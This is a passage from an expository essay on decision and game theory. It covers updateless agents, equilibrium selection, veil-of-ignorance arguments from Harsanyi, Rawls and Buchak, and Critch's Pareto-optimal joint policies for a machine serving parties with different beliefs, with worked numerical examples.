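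Updatelessness can also add equilibria to a game. Take the earlier case in which Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. If both of them update, the threat is not credible, and the only outcome is that Bob steals and Alice doesn't punish him. If only Alice is updateless, her threat deters him. But if Bob is updateless too, he can adopt a policy of stealing no matter what she threatens, and her best reply to that policy is not to punish him. The game then has two equilibria, one in which Alice would always punish theft and Bob never steals, and one in which Bob always steals and Alice never punishes him. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other adapts.

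According to Demski, most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium have them play the game many times, either in reality or in their imaginations. In one standard model, called fictitious play, each player counts the other's past moves, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and makes the best reply.

Suppose that Alice and Bob play Chicken this way, and that each treats their starting opinion as if it came from 20 earlier rounds. If Alice starts at 5% and Bob at 20%, she dares and he swerves in the first round. That makes her more confident and him more cautious, so they repeat these moves forever, and the player with the more timid prior always gives way. If both start at 5%, they crash in the first two rounds. They then both swerve until the share of daring in their records falls below a tenth, when both dare again in the same round. After the first two crashes, they crash in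 about one round out of ten, and each loses 1 per round on average, whereas always swerving would have given them 0. Real players would presumably notice the pattern, but players who follow this learning rule can't use it.

Learning doesn't free agents from their priors. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes an agent whose prior makes it likely that any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent will depart from that policy only if it already expects very little from following it, so it may never gather the evidence that would correct its belief. For this reason, one can't prove any meaningful convergence result for Bayesian agents in an unknown environment with other agents without further assumptions about the prior. The paper does prove that another kind of agent converges to approximate Nash equilibria in a very wide range of settings.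 These agents are asymptotically optimal, meaning they eventually do about as well as the best policy for their actual environment. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a more hopeful example, showing that Bayesian agents that learn about each other in a repeated game can converge to mutual cooperation, provided that each agent's prior gives some weight to the truth. It also finds that the choice of prior is important in determining which equilibrium they reach. This evidence is mixed for Demski. It confirms that the prior matters a great deal with several agents, but it shows this for agents that update as well. Updating also gives an agent the chance to discover that its prior was wrong about the other player, if it survives the mistake.

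### Learning turns one game into many

If Alice and Bob learn about each other through repeated play, they each have a reason to consider how their moves affect what the other learns. Alice might dare in Chicken, and accept a few crashes, to teach Bob to swerve. She is then playing a different game from the one she set out to learn. Demski credits Yoav Shoham and colleagues with pointing out how odd it is to use repeated play to learn how to play a game once.

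Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) argues that this happens even in a game played only once. To predict what Bob will do, Alice works through similar problems that are small enough for her to solve, including the same game played by agents who have had less time to think. She treats the results as earlier rounds. They are earlier in what Demski calls "logical time", in which a calculation comes after the calculations it depends on. Alice can therefore play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If Bob reasons the same way, they can both cooperate.

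The folk theorems mentioned earlier then apply too, so if the players care enough about later rounds, many bad patterns of play are also equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one defects), a player can always get at least 1 by defecting. So any pattern that gives both players more than 1 on average can be an equilibrium.

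Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ, and that both players follow Grim Trigger, the strategy that FairBot resembled. A player who defects gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is 1/2 or more. Now suppose that both players plan to cooperate only in every tenth round, to defect in the other nine, and to defect forever if anyone departs from the plan. A player who defects in a cooperative round again gains 1, but loses 1 only in later cooperative rounds. Following the plan is therefore at least as good as defecting in those rounds if δ¹⁰ is at least 1/2, or δ is at least about 0.93. In the other nine rounds, a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to do so. Two rational players can therefore average about 1.1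 each when they could have had 2, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

Once the players learn to reason about each other, defecting is no longer the only equilibrium, as it was in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They now have to avoid the bad equilibria, as in a repeated game. Demski regards this as some progress, since a good equilibrium now exists, but he reports that bad equilibria have been difficult to avoid in the decision procedures people know how to write down.

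Demski argues that players can't escape the problem by playing the whole repeated game many times to learn which equilibrium to aim for, because this just creates a longer repeated game. Making the other player forget earlier games doesn't help much if Alice remembers them, and if she forgets too, she isn't learning. A commenter suggested letting the players learn from earlier games without letting their strategies depend on what happened in them. Demski answered that each player as a whole would still depend on the earlier games. Learning is therefore hard to separate from strategy. In Chicken, for example, a learning method could test whether going straight causes the other player to learn to swerve, and a method that did this would outperform one that didn't.

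Demski concludes that selecting an equilibrium seems to require learning, and that learning requires updating in some sense. He knows of ways to get agents into equilibrium without it, but they seem artificial to him. He similarly interprets FairBot as a player that learns from imaginary rounds.

He doesn't conclude that agents should give up updatelessness entirely. The learning could be purely logical, so that an agent updates on what it works out about how the other player reasons but remains updateless about coins and other observable facts. Being updateless about those still seems wiser to him, though he is uncomfortable with treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. In the discussion under Soto's post, another commenter said this was the natural place to draw the line. Soto doubted that the line is sharp, but his main worry was that other agents might not respect it. If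 he were very sure that everyone else had given up the advantages of ignoring the results of their calculations, he would do the same. But agents who hadn't might be able to exploit those who had. The choice of how updateless to be therefore has more than one possible equilibrium. Soto adds that it doesn't help to say everyone should use the decision theory that leads to the nicest equilibrium, since agents may disagree about what is nice.

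### No best player

Commenters on Demski's 2019 post mostly accepted that UDT doesn't specify how different agents should coordinate, but disputed whether this counts against it. One of them, cousin_it, wrote that there is no best player of multiplayer games, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. The choice of a theory for picking the best player depends on this too, and so on without end. He still thought that UDT solves part of the problem, and that people should try to solve a bigger part.

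Another commenter offered a simple argument for this. If a game has several Nash equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on which player one meets. In Chicken, for example, it is best to dare against a player who swerves and to swerve against one who dares. The same is true of contests between programs like FairBot, because for any program, one can write another that tries to defect specifically against it.

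Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone, but didn't think this settled the matter. No policy works in every environment for a single agent either, and decision theory handles this by saying which policy is best given the agent's uncertainty. He found that answer fairly satisfying and saw nothing like it in standard game theory. A Nash equilibrium assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, and it is hard to see how they could know this when a game has several.

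He would like a theory in which game theory is simply an application of decision theory, with no special rules for reasoning about other agents. *Comments on McClennen* similarly says that the peculiarities come when an agent's choice of strategy is itself evidence about its environment, and that the big divide is not between games against nature and games against rational agents.

The next commenter denied that game theory involves any special reasoning. Game theory describes the competition among three types of side-blotched lizard with different mating strategies, although the lizards presumably don't reason about it. When players do reason, game theory shows that no player can reason its way out of a bad situation on its own. The commenter therefore sees game theory as an upper bound on every possible decision theory. On this view, blaming UDT for failing to coordinate different agents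 is like blaming an engine for not exceeding the efficiency that physics allows.

The reply is persuasive up to a point. Each player in the Chicken example did the best it could given its beliefs, and no theory that advises one player at a time can guarantee that the other's beliefs will fit. But part of Demski's complaint is that an updateless agent is worse placed than an updating one to find out which equilibrium it is in. That limit applies to both kinds of agent, so it can't show that he is wrong. The repeated tosses in the mugging suggest that the updateless agent's disadvantage is smaller than he implies when the evidence doesn't depend on its policy. The disadvantage remains when the evidence is about someone reacting to that policy.

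The same exchange happened again under Soto's post. One commenter wrote that what people want from decision theory can't be achieved except in very simple situations, roughly those that can be described as single-player games, and that it would be better to accept this. Soto largely agreed that the obstacle lies in strategic interaction, at least as people currently model it, and that no general solution will remove it. He added that agents who already know a good deal about their situation may have practical ways around it, perhaps good enough to make the problem almost disappear, though he wasn't sure he was that optimistic.

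Soto argues that even very intelligent agents wouldn't necessarily find those ways. His argument concerns superintelligent AIs, but it applies to any agents that become more capable together. A clever enough machine can beat a human at Go, because the difficulty of that task is fixed, but improving doesn't make it easier for the machine to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks that reaching a Pareto optimal outcome is more like playing the copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to cheat the arrangement and take a little more. The ability to coordinate might grow much faster than the ability to cheat, so that agents above some level would coordinate easily, but he regards that as an additional assumption that needs its own defence.

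## The case for a shared veil of ignorance, and what it leaves unsettled

Demski objects that each updateless agent chooses from behind its own veil. Moral philosophers have long used a veil of ignorance that everyone shares, which they can stipulate because they decide what the people in their thought experiments know. If updateless agents could step behind such a veil, they would have a common standpoint and perhaps a common policy. But the philosophers who use a shared veil disagree about what people would choose behind it, and it hides different facts from those an updateless agent sets aside.

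### An equal chance of being anyone

In 1953 the economist John Harsanyi asked how a person would rank societies if she had the same chance of ending up in each position in them. He took her answer to be a moral judgement, since she would have no way to favour herself. Another economist, William Vickrey, had published a similar idea in 1945. In a society of n people, she gives each position a probability of 1/n. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks societies by

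(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where u₁ is the utility of the first person, and so on. This is average utility, so Harsanyi concluded that an impartial person would be a utilitarian.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, points out that Vickrey and Harsanyi hid different things from this person. In Vickrey's version, she doesn't know her future income but keeps her own tastes. From 1955, Harsanyi also asked her to set aside her tastes and judge each position by the tastes of whoever occupies it. If she hates opera, she still has to count an opera lover's season ticket as a benefit. Mongin prefers Harsanyi's version because someone who applies her own tastes to everybody is not yet impartial.

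### Rawls's refusal of probabilities

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing principles for their society's basic institutions without knowing their own class, natural abilities, aims or psychology. He called this the original position. Unlike Harsanyi, he didn't let them assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy, so they can't calculate an average. He argued that they should use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Once basic liberties are secure, maximin leads them to arrange income, opportunities and other all-purpose goods for the benefit of the worst-off group.

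Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains that Rawls forbade probabilities because he wanted more from the veil than impartiality. Rawls wanted principles that hold for people simply as free and equal persons, whatever the history or economy of their society. So he let in "just enough information to make the agreement rational" and left out the number of people in each class.

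Rawls also argued that the worst-off would find utilitarianism hard to accept, because they may have to live with less so that people who already have more can gain. Under maximin, the better-off also give something up, but they are still more fortunate than the others.

Philosophers still dispute whether people in the original position would choose Rawls's principle. Johan Gustafsson has argued that they wouldn't. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. They add that fairness takes precedence over rationality in the original position.

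### Buchak's rule in between

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) accepts Harsanyi's assumptions that a person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone and that everyone can compare utilities across people. She rejects his rule for choosing under risk, expected utility maximization, but her alternative is less risk-averse than maximin.

In her example, policy X gives 20% of people a utility of 1, 50% a utility of 4, 29% a utility of 6 and 1% a utility of 7. Policy Y gives everyone 4. The average under X is 4.01, so Harsanyi would choose X. Y is better by maximin, because the worst-off get only 1 under X.

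Buchak builds up the value of X in steps. Everyone gets at least 1, 80% get at least 3 more than that, 30% get at least another 2, and 1% get another 1. Average utility multiplies each step by the share of people who receive it. Buchak instead multiplies it by r(p), where p is that share and r is a "risk function" that describes how much the chooser cares about benefits she might not get. For a cautious chooser with r(p) = p², X is worth

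1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001

so she prefers Y. But if Y gave everyone only 3, she would switch to X, while maximin would still favour Y.

Buchak thinks many risk functions are rational, so she needs a reason for everyone behind the veil to use the same one. She bases it on how people choose for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would help a pulled muscle a little. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but someone who doesn't know his attitude to risk should give him ice. Buchak argues that we should choose for others as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless we know they have a different one. If everyone behind the veil does this, they all agree on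 a rule that gives the worse-off extra weight without ignoring anyone else.

Weithman objects to the assumption of equal chances. To work out her chance of landing in a given class, a person has to know how many people will be in it, and that depends on the principles she is choosing. Under average utilitarianism, for example, the size of each class depends on what wages people would demand for necessary jobs, how they value leisure, and how much they envy each other. He doubts that anyone could know all this.

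Buchak answers this kind of objection by imagining that we discover a law of human behaviour, according to which certain institutions always put 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of the other two. Knowing this law wouldn't tempt anyone to favour herself, so Buchak sees no reason to hide it. Weithman replies that any such law would hold only under particular cultural and economic conditions. People who relied on it would be choosing principles for a society with those conditions, and couldn't then use the principles to judge whether the conditions were just. His objection applies only to a society's basic institutions, and he allows that Buchak's method may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources.

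*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) makes a different criticism. When a policy's consequences are themselves uncertain, Buchak's approach sometimes recommends choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals, and sometimes recommends choices that are certain to produce a worse distribution.

Agents who wanted to share a veil would therefore have to agree on how much it hides and on how to choose behind it. These philosophers haven't managed that, although they are all trying to be impartial.

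### What the two veils hide

An updateless agent has a more basic reason not to adopt any of these rules. It ignores its observations when it judges policies, but still judges them by its own utility function. In the counterfactual mugging, Alice sets aside how the coin landed but still wants the money for herself.

The moral veil works in almost the opposite way. Harsanyi's observer can know the income and tastes of everyone in the society, but she doesn't know which person's interests are her own.

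Suppose Alice can take $100 or have $1,000 sent to Bob, and Bob can do nothing for her in return. If she cares only about her own money, she takes the $100, and she would have chosen the same policy before observing anything. If she thought she was equally likely to be Alice or Bob, and that a dollar was worth the same to both, she would send the money, because sending it yields an average of $500 and taking the $100 yields an average of $50. Being updateless does not by itself give an agent that is sure of its values a reason to choose impartially.

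It may still have a reason to trade. Say Alice values only paperclips and Bob values only lollipops. In one possible world, each of them could make 10 paperclips or 1 lollipop, and in the other, 1 paperclip or 10 lollipops. At even odds, Alice expects 5.5 paperclips if she works alone. If they both make whichever is easier, she expects 10, because she gets 20 in one world and none in the other. An updateless Alice who has made this bargain, and whose policy Bob can predict, will make lollipops for him even after she learns she is in the lollipop world. She does this only for the sake of paperclips, and the bargain looks worthwhile to her only if her prior gives the paperclip world a probability above 1/11.

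Buchak's work suggests one connection between the two veils. She says a risk function can be understood as a measure of justice among a person's "future possible selves", since it determines how much the worse-off ones count. UDT weights possible selves by probability alone, as Harsanyi weights people. In the mugging with $100 at stake and a prize of $1,000, an agent with r(p) = p² would value paying at −100 + 0.25 × 1,100 = $175, so it would still pay. It would refuse if the prize were below $300, whereas an agent that maximises expected value pays for any prize above $100. An agent using maximin would never pay, because the worst outcome of paying is a $100 loss. The decision rule therefore makes a difference even when everyone behind the veil is a version of the same agent.

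### Going back to before one's values

It is a little odd for an agent to set aside its knowledge of who and where it is but keep its knowledge of what it cares about. If its prior also included uncertainty about its values, the updateless veil would hide much of what the moral veil hides.

One way to create a shared veil of ignorance is to have the agent choose a policy that depends on its utility function as well as its observations. Before it knows which utility function it will have, it looks for a policy that does well across all of them. But then it has to add up the utilities of possible selves who want different things, and there is no standard way to do that. It could instead judge policies by some earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how its values should develop. Those preferences would determine how much each possible self counts, and another agent's earlier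 preferences might weight them differently.

*Geometric UDT* models uncertainty about values as uncertainty about a fact. The agent has a single utility function that behaves like one function or another depending on the facts. In "puppy world" it values puppies, and in "rainbow world" it values rainbows. UDT can handle this without any change. If the agent will find out which world it is in, and what it does in one world has no effect on the other, the best policy is to make puppies in puppy world and rainbows in rainbow world. The problem is harder when the agent can advance one goal at the other's expense, because the combined utility function then has to specify how many rainbows in rainbow world are worth one puppy in puppy world.

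Probabilities can matter as much as these exchange rates. Imagine agents that each care only about the people of the world they come from. A large world contains 999,999 such agents and a small world contains one. If they all follow policy S, the small world is ruined, and the outcome is worth 1 to each agent from the large world and 0 to the agent from the small one. If they don't follow S, the outcome is worth 0 to each agent from the large world and 10 to the agent from the small one. An agent that doesn't know where it comes from, and thinks it equally likely to be any of the million, expects about 1 from S and 0.00001 from the alternative. It therefore adopts S, and if it then discovers that it comes from the small world, it still helps to ruin that world, even though it cares only about the people there.

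Harsanyi could defend this as an impartial decision. Others may feel that an agent that has learned whom it is supposed to care about should care about them. It could do so by updating on evidence about its values while remaining updateless about everything else. But an agent that doesn't yet know its values can arrange for each of its possible selves to make small sacrifices that greatly benefit the others, so that all of them can expect to gain. An agent that updates on its values gives up those arrangements, unless its later selves can predict one another well enough to make similar bargains afterwards.

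It is also hard to say which evidence is about values. Doubling the probability of a world, relative to the others, has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling the utilities of everything that happens there. An outsider who saw only the choices couldn't tell whether the agent thought that world was likely or cared about it a lot.

### The choice of units and the choice of fallback

Suppose Alice and Bob do agree to choose as if each might be either person. They have three joint policies to choose from. Policy A gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob 2, policy B gives them 5 each, and policy C gives Alice 2 and Bob 8. Assume for now that they can't choose by lottery.

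If both are sure of their values, Alice wants A and Bob wants C, whether or not they are updateless. If each instead has an equal chance of being either person, both value A at 6 and the other two policies at 5, so they both choose A.

However, a utility function only represents a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Doubling all of Bob's utilities gives another function that represents the same preferences. His utilities are now 4, 10 and 16, the averages become 7, 7.5 and 9, and the choice moves from A to C, although nothing about Alice or Bob has changed. Mongin notes that rescaling one person's utilities amounts to giving people unequal weights in the sum.

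Other rules also depend on the units, though less heavily. The table shows which policy each rule selects. Its last two rows use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

| Rule | Bob's utilities as first given | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | A | C | C |
| Buchak's rule, with r(p) = p² | B | B | C |
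| Maximin | B | B | A |
| Nash product, disagreement point (0, 0) | B | B | B |
| Nash product, disagreement point (4, 0) | A | A | A |

Maximin changes to A in the last column because Bob's 2 has become 8, so he no longer looks badly off.

The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point but not on the units of utility. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the products for A, B and C are 20, 25 and 16, so B wins. Multiplying Bob's utilities by any positive number multiplies all three products by the same amount, so B still wins. But if Alice can get 4 without Bob's agreement, her gain is 6 under A and 1 under B, and C would leave her worse off than no deal. The products for A and B are then 12 and 5, so A wins.

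If lotteries are allowed, tossing a coin between A and C gives Alice an average of 6 and Bob 5, so Alice prefers the toss to B and Bob is indifferent. The Nash solution is then a weighted lottery that selects A about 54% of the time and C otherwise. If Alice has a fallback of 4, the lottery selects A about 79% of the time.

Alice and Bob must therefore agree on how to compare their utilities before they can use an average, and on what happens if they don't reach a deal before they can use the Nash product. They would have bargained over the same things without a veil. A person who really didn't know whether she was Alice or Bob would have no stake in this argument, but also no way to settle it. Andrew Critch's theorem on joint policies, which has Harsanyi's weighted sum as a special case, also leaves open which weights the parties should use.

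Harsanyi believed that the units could be settled objectively, because someone who understood human psychology should be able to tell how much satisfaction each of two people would get, even if they prefer different things. Rawls doubted that people behind the veil could make such comparisons. Even if Harsanyi is right, Alice and Bob would still have to agree to weight their satisfactions equally. An updateless Alice who is sure that she is Alice has no reason to agree to this.

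### Impartial people with different priors

Harsanyi's argument has a weak point even when everyone uses the same units. He moves from impartiality to ignorance, and then to equal chances. Mongin finds the second step especially easy to criticise. It relies on the principle that someone who knows nothing about several possibilities should consider them equally likely. Many Bayesians reject that principle and hold that a rational person may start from any consistent set of probabilities.

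If so, each observer has her own weighted sum. With the original utilities for A, B and C, an observer who assigns probability p to being Alice values A at 2 + 8p, B at 5 and C at 8 − 6p. She chooses A if p is above 3/7, or about 43%, and C if it is below. She never chooses B. If Alice sets p at 50% and Bob sets it at 40%, Alice chooses A and Bob chooses C, though both have ignored which person they are.

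Like Buchak, one could require equal chances on moral grounds, as a way of treating people equally. Mongin objects that this approach assumes from the start the equal weights it is supposed to derive, so the veil no longer does much to support them.

Mongin compares this dispute to the one over the common prior assumption in game theory. Harsanyi took the same side in both. In the late 1960s he proposed the common prior as the foundation for games in which players have different information, and other game theorists have since questioned it. Demski's argument that agents stand behind separate veils therefore also applies to Harsanyi's observers, unless something gives them the same prior.

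The observers may also disagree about which lives are better. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker would each rather be the other. Each understands exactly what the other's life is like, including the other's tastes. Harsanyi thought that with enough knowledge of psychology, all observers would rank such lives the same way. Mongin answers that psychology might allow everyone to predict how satisfied the two will be, but this wouldn't show which of them an observer should prefer to be. Without the assumption that observers agree, Harsanyi's theorem gives each observer her own average, and these averages may rank societies differently.

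Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, argue more generally that the veil removes only disagreements that come from self-interest. Deeper moral disagreements survive, but their structure changes because people are no longer trying to get a larger share for themselves. Bargaining theory doesn't fit this situation well, so Muldoon and colleagues suggest models of consensus instead.

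In a typical model of this kind, people repeatedly move their opinions towards those of others, and further towards those of people they respect more. Suppose Alice thinks her interests deserve 50% of the weight and Bob thinks they deserve 40%. If each gives the other's opinion as much weight as their own, they meet at 45% and choose A. If Alice does this but Bob gives her opinion only a tenth of the weight in each round, they end up close to 42% and choose C. They agree either way, but the more stubborn person has more influence over the result. An updateless agent would use its own prior to choose a policy on whether to take part and how stubborn to be.

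### Unknown chances

Harsanyi gives people behind the veil exact probabilities, while Rawls gives them none. If these people instead had only a rough idea of the probabilities, their choices would depend on how they feel about ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

Many people prefer to bet on a coin known to be fair rather than one that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, even though a bet on heads wins with probability one half in both cases. Experimenters have found this preference among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

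Ambiguity aversion resembles ordinary risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $0 or $100. Someone who is averse to ambiguity prefers a definite 50% chance of winning to an even gamble between no chance and certainty. If this caution is reasonable, Buchak's principle about choosing for others seems to require it behind the veil, because the principle calls for the most cautious reasonable attitude.

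One can represent this preference by treating chances as valuable in themselves, so that a 50% chance of a good life is worth, say, 0.7 as much as a certain one, but the resulting rule is neither Harsanyi's nor Buchak's. A person with such preferences cares what the chances were even after she knows the outcome. If a patient died of kidney failure, she might think it matters whether he had a fair chance of getting the hospital's only kidney. The veil argument leads to average utility only if people don't care about chances in this way.

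Behind the veil, a person's chance of being well off is the share of people who are well off, so caring about that chance means caring about how welfare is distributed. A comfortable life counts for more in a society where everyone has one than in one where half the people are poor. This makes the rule egalitarian, because the value of one person's welfare depends on what others have.

Utilitarians can respond that ambiguity aversion is irrational, or that people behind the veil should know the exact chances. They could also conclude that the veil is a poor guide if the choice made behind it depends so much on fine details. Nobody in this dispute is favouring their own interests, so hiding those interests more thoroughly wouldn't resolve it.

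### Coalitions of three

Veil arguments usually assume that everyone behind the veil reaches a single agreement. With three or more people, some might do better by making a separate agreement that excludes the others.

Suppose three people can produce 12 units if they all cooperate, any two can produce 10, and a person alone produces nothing. None of them knows what position they will occupy in the society they form, so they propose equal shares of 4. But any two can leave and take 5 each. The person left out can then offer one of the pair 6 to change partners and keep 4. The newly excluded person can make a similar offer.

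No division of the 12 units stops this, because each pair must receive at least 10 to keep it from leaving. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 30. That sum counts everyone twice, so there would have to be at least 15 units to divide.

In this example, all three people agree on every number and have the same prior. The veil hides which social position each will hold, but it doesn't prevent two of them from making a binding agreement. Rawls's original position avoids this problem because its members have no basis for forming coalitions. Updateless agents might have one, since a policy can include a commitment to cooperate with some agents and not others.

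## The case for a joint policy that keeps each party's own prior

To share a veil of ignorance, Alice and Bob would have to set aside their knowledge of who they are, and they would still need to agree on probabilities. They could instead keep their own values and priors and look for a joint policy that each of them expects to do well from. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what the best such policies have in common. In his setting, two parties, such as two countries or a couple, are about to build or buy a machine that will act for both of them. Their goals and their beliefs about how the world works differ, and they settle the machine's policy before it observes anything. The mathematics would be the same if Alice and Bob carried out the policy themselves.

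### Awarding a cake by its colour

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with a cake. A robot will look at the cake and then give all of it to Alice, all of it to Bob, or half to each. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, whatever its colour. The cake will be either red or green. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and each knows what the other believes.

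An even split is worth 20 to each of them. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own probabilities, and Bob expects 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 by his. So both prefer this policy to the split.

The policy is a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell compare it to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year may not matter to anything else the two people do, but whoever settles the bet needs to know it.

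Alice and Bob gain from betting only because they disagree so much. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, so each of them must be more than two-thirds sure of their colour to prefer the bet. If Alice gave red 60% and Bob gave it 40%, awarding the cake by colour would be worth 18 to each, so they would do better to split it.

### Weights that move with the evidence

Critch proves that every fixed weighting of Alice's and Bob's utilities leaves at least one of them worse off, by their own estimate, than the bet does. With fixed weights, the robot puts a weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's, looks at the cake, and maximises the weighted sum. The colour doesn't affect what a piece is worth once the robot has seen the cake, so each division has the same weighted sum whether the cake is red or green. The robot therefore always gives everything to Alice if r is above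 2/3, everything to Bob if r is below 1/3, and half to each if r is in between. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Alice, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Bob would still never get more than half.

His theorem gives the rule that a Pareto optimal policy has to follow instead. At each step, the machine chooses the act that maximises

w_A · P_A(o | a) · E_A[U_A] + w_B · P_B(o | a) · E_B[U_B]

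Here w_A and w_B are the starting weights of Alice and Bob, which add up to 1. The letter o stands for everything the machine has observed so far, and a for everything it has done. P_A(o | a) is the probability of those observations given those acts, under Alice's prior. E_A[U_A] is the utility Alice would now expect if the machine took the act being considered and then followed the rest of the policy. The terms for Bob work the same way. One solves this recursive rule backwards, finding the best last act for every possible history, then the best act before that, and so on.

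The machine therefore uses Alice's beliefs to judge how well an act serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge how well it serves Bob. It also shifts weight towards whichever of them predicted its observations better.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving the cake to Alice scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it to Bob scores 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. So Alice gets the cake. If it is green, Bob gets it by the same calculation.

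The shifts build up with each observation. If Alice and Bob each kept their prediction for a second cake and treated the two colors as independent, two red cakes would give Alice 81 times Bob's weight and almost complete control over the robot's goals. Both can accept this because each expects to gain influence. After one cake, Alice expects to hold 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the weight, and Bob expects the same for himself.

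In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) present the same generalisation of Harsanyi's weighted sum to parties with different priors. They also build a simple agent that works this way and examine its behaviour in a simple environment.

### A world drawn by a weighted coin

The proof turns the problem of two parties into a problem for one agent:

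1. Before the machine starts, Alice and Bob can choose between policies by lottery. If two policies give them certain pairs of expected utilities, a lottery can give them any pair on the line between. The pairs they can reach therefore form a shape without dents, and each point on its upper right edge maximises w_A × (Alice's expected utility) + w_B × (Bob's expected utility) for some choice of weights.
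2. Now imagine that someone tosses a weighted coin before anything else happens. With probability w_A, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. With probability w_B, it works as Bob believes and only his counts. The machine never sees the coin.
3. In this invented problem, the expected utility of a policy is exactly the weighted sum from step 1. So a policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob if it is the best policy for a single agent facing the invented problem with suitable weights.
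4. Decision theorists already know how a single agent finds its best act after each history. Writing out that calculation separately for the two sides of the coin gives Critch's rule.

If Bob's weight is zero, the chosen policy might leave out something that would help him without hurting Alice. Such a policy is still Pareto optimal by Critch's definition, because no alternative is better for both.

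This proof helps explain why the weights move. The machine is updating its probabilities for an imaginary coin toss. If the coin is fair, a red cake raises the probability that the coin chose Alice's world from 50% to 90%.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their priors always give the observations the same probability. That factor then cancels out of the comparison, so the weights stay constant and the machine maximises w_A U_A + w_B U_B. Harsanyi derived the same formula in a 1955 theorem that doesn't rely on his veil. If probabilities are known, the members of a group and the group itself all maximise expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. Critch's result shows how much this theorem depends on the members sharing the same probabilities.

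The proof also implies that Alice and Bob can act like one updateless agent even though their priors differ. Their joint policy has the highest expected utility under a single prior, which covers both how the world works and whose utility counts, and the policy is judged by that prior throughout. But neither of them believes this prior. It treats whose values matter as a matter of fact, as *Geometric UDT* does with its puppy world and rainbow world, and it ties the answer to whose beliefs are true. Critch calls the coin "merely a fiction" and adds that a person who acted on such a mixture might feel that they were answering moral questions by observing the world.

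Updatelessness also helps Alice and Bob keep the bargain. Once Bob has seen a red cake, an updating Bob would rather have half of it than none, so someone or something has to enforce the deal. An updateless Bob still values the policy at 27 and lets Alice have the cake. However, Critch's theorem uses the beliefs each party holds when they make the deal, which need not be the prior of an updateless agent. By then they have learned about the world and about each other, and they might have struck a different bargain earlier.

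### A deal in the joint mugging

The same approach helps with the joint counterfactual mugging. In that problem, Alice wanted them both to risk $100 for a possible $1,000 each because she thought tails had a 50% chance, but Bob didn't want to because he put the chance at 5%. If they can't make a deal, Bob refuses.

Suppose they can, and Alice promises to refund Bob's $100 on heads. She expects 0.5 × (−200) + 0.5 × 1,000 = $400, and he expects 0.05 × 1,000 = $50. Both prefer this to refusing, which is worth $0. Bob would accept any refund above about $47, and Alice would offer up to $900, so they only have to negotiate the size of the refund.

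They can both gain from a further trade. Bob values his possible $1,000 at only $50 because he thinks tails is so unlikely, while Alice values it at $500. If she buys it from him by agreeing to pay another $200 on heads, she expects to gain $400 and he expects to gain $140.

Critch's step-by-step rule doesn't cover this case. It chooses the act for each history separately, but Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agents would do on heads. Critch says that assuming a clear line between a machine and its environment is highly inappropriate when others may copy or simulate the machine. Alice and Bob can still compare whole policies by a weighted sum of their expected utilities, as in the first step of the proof.

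### Agreement for opposite reasons

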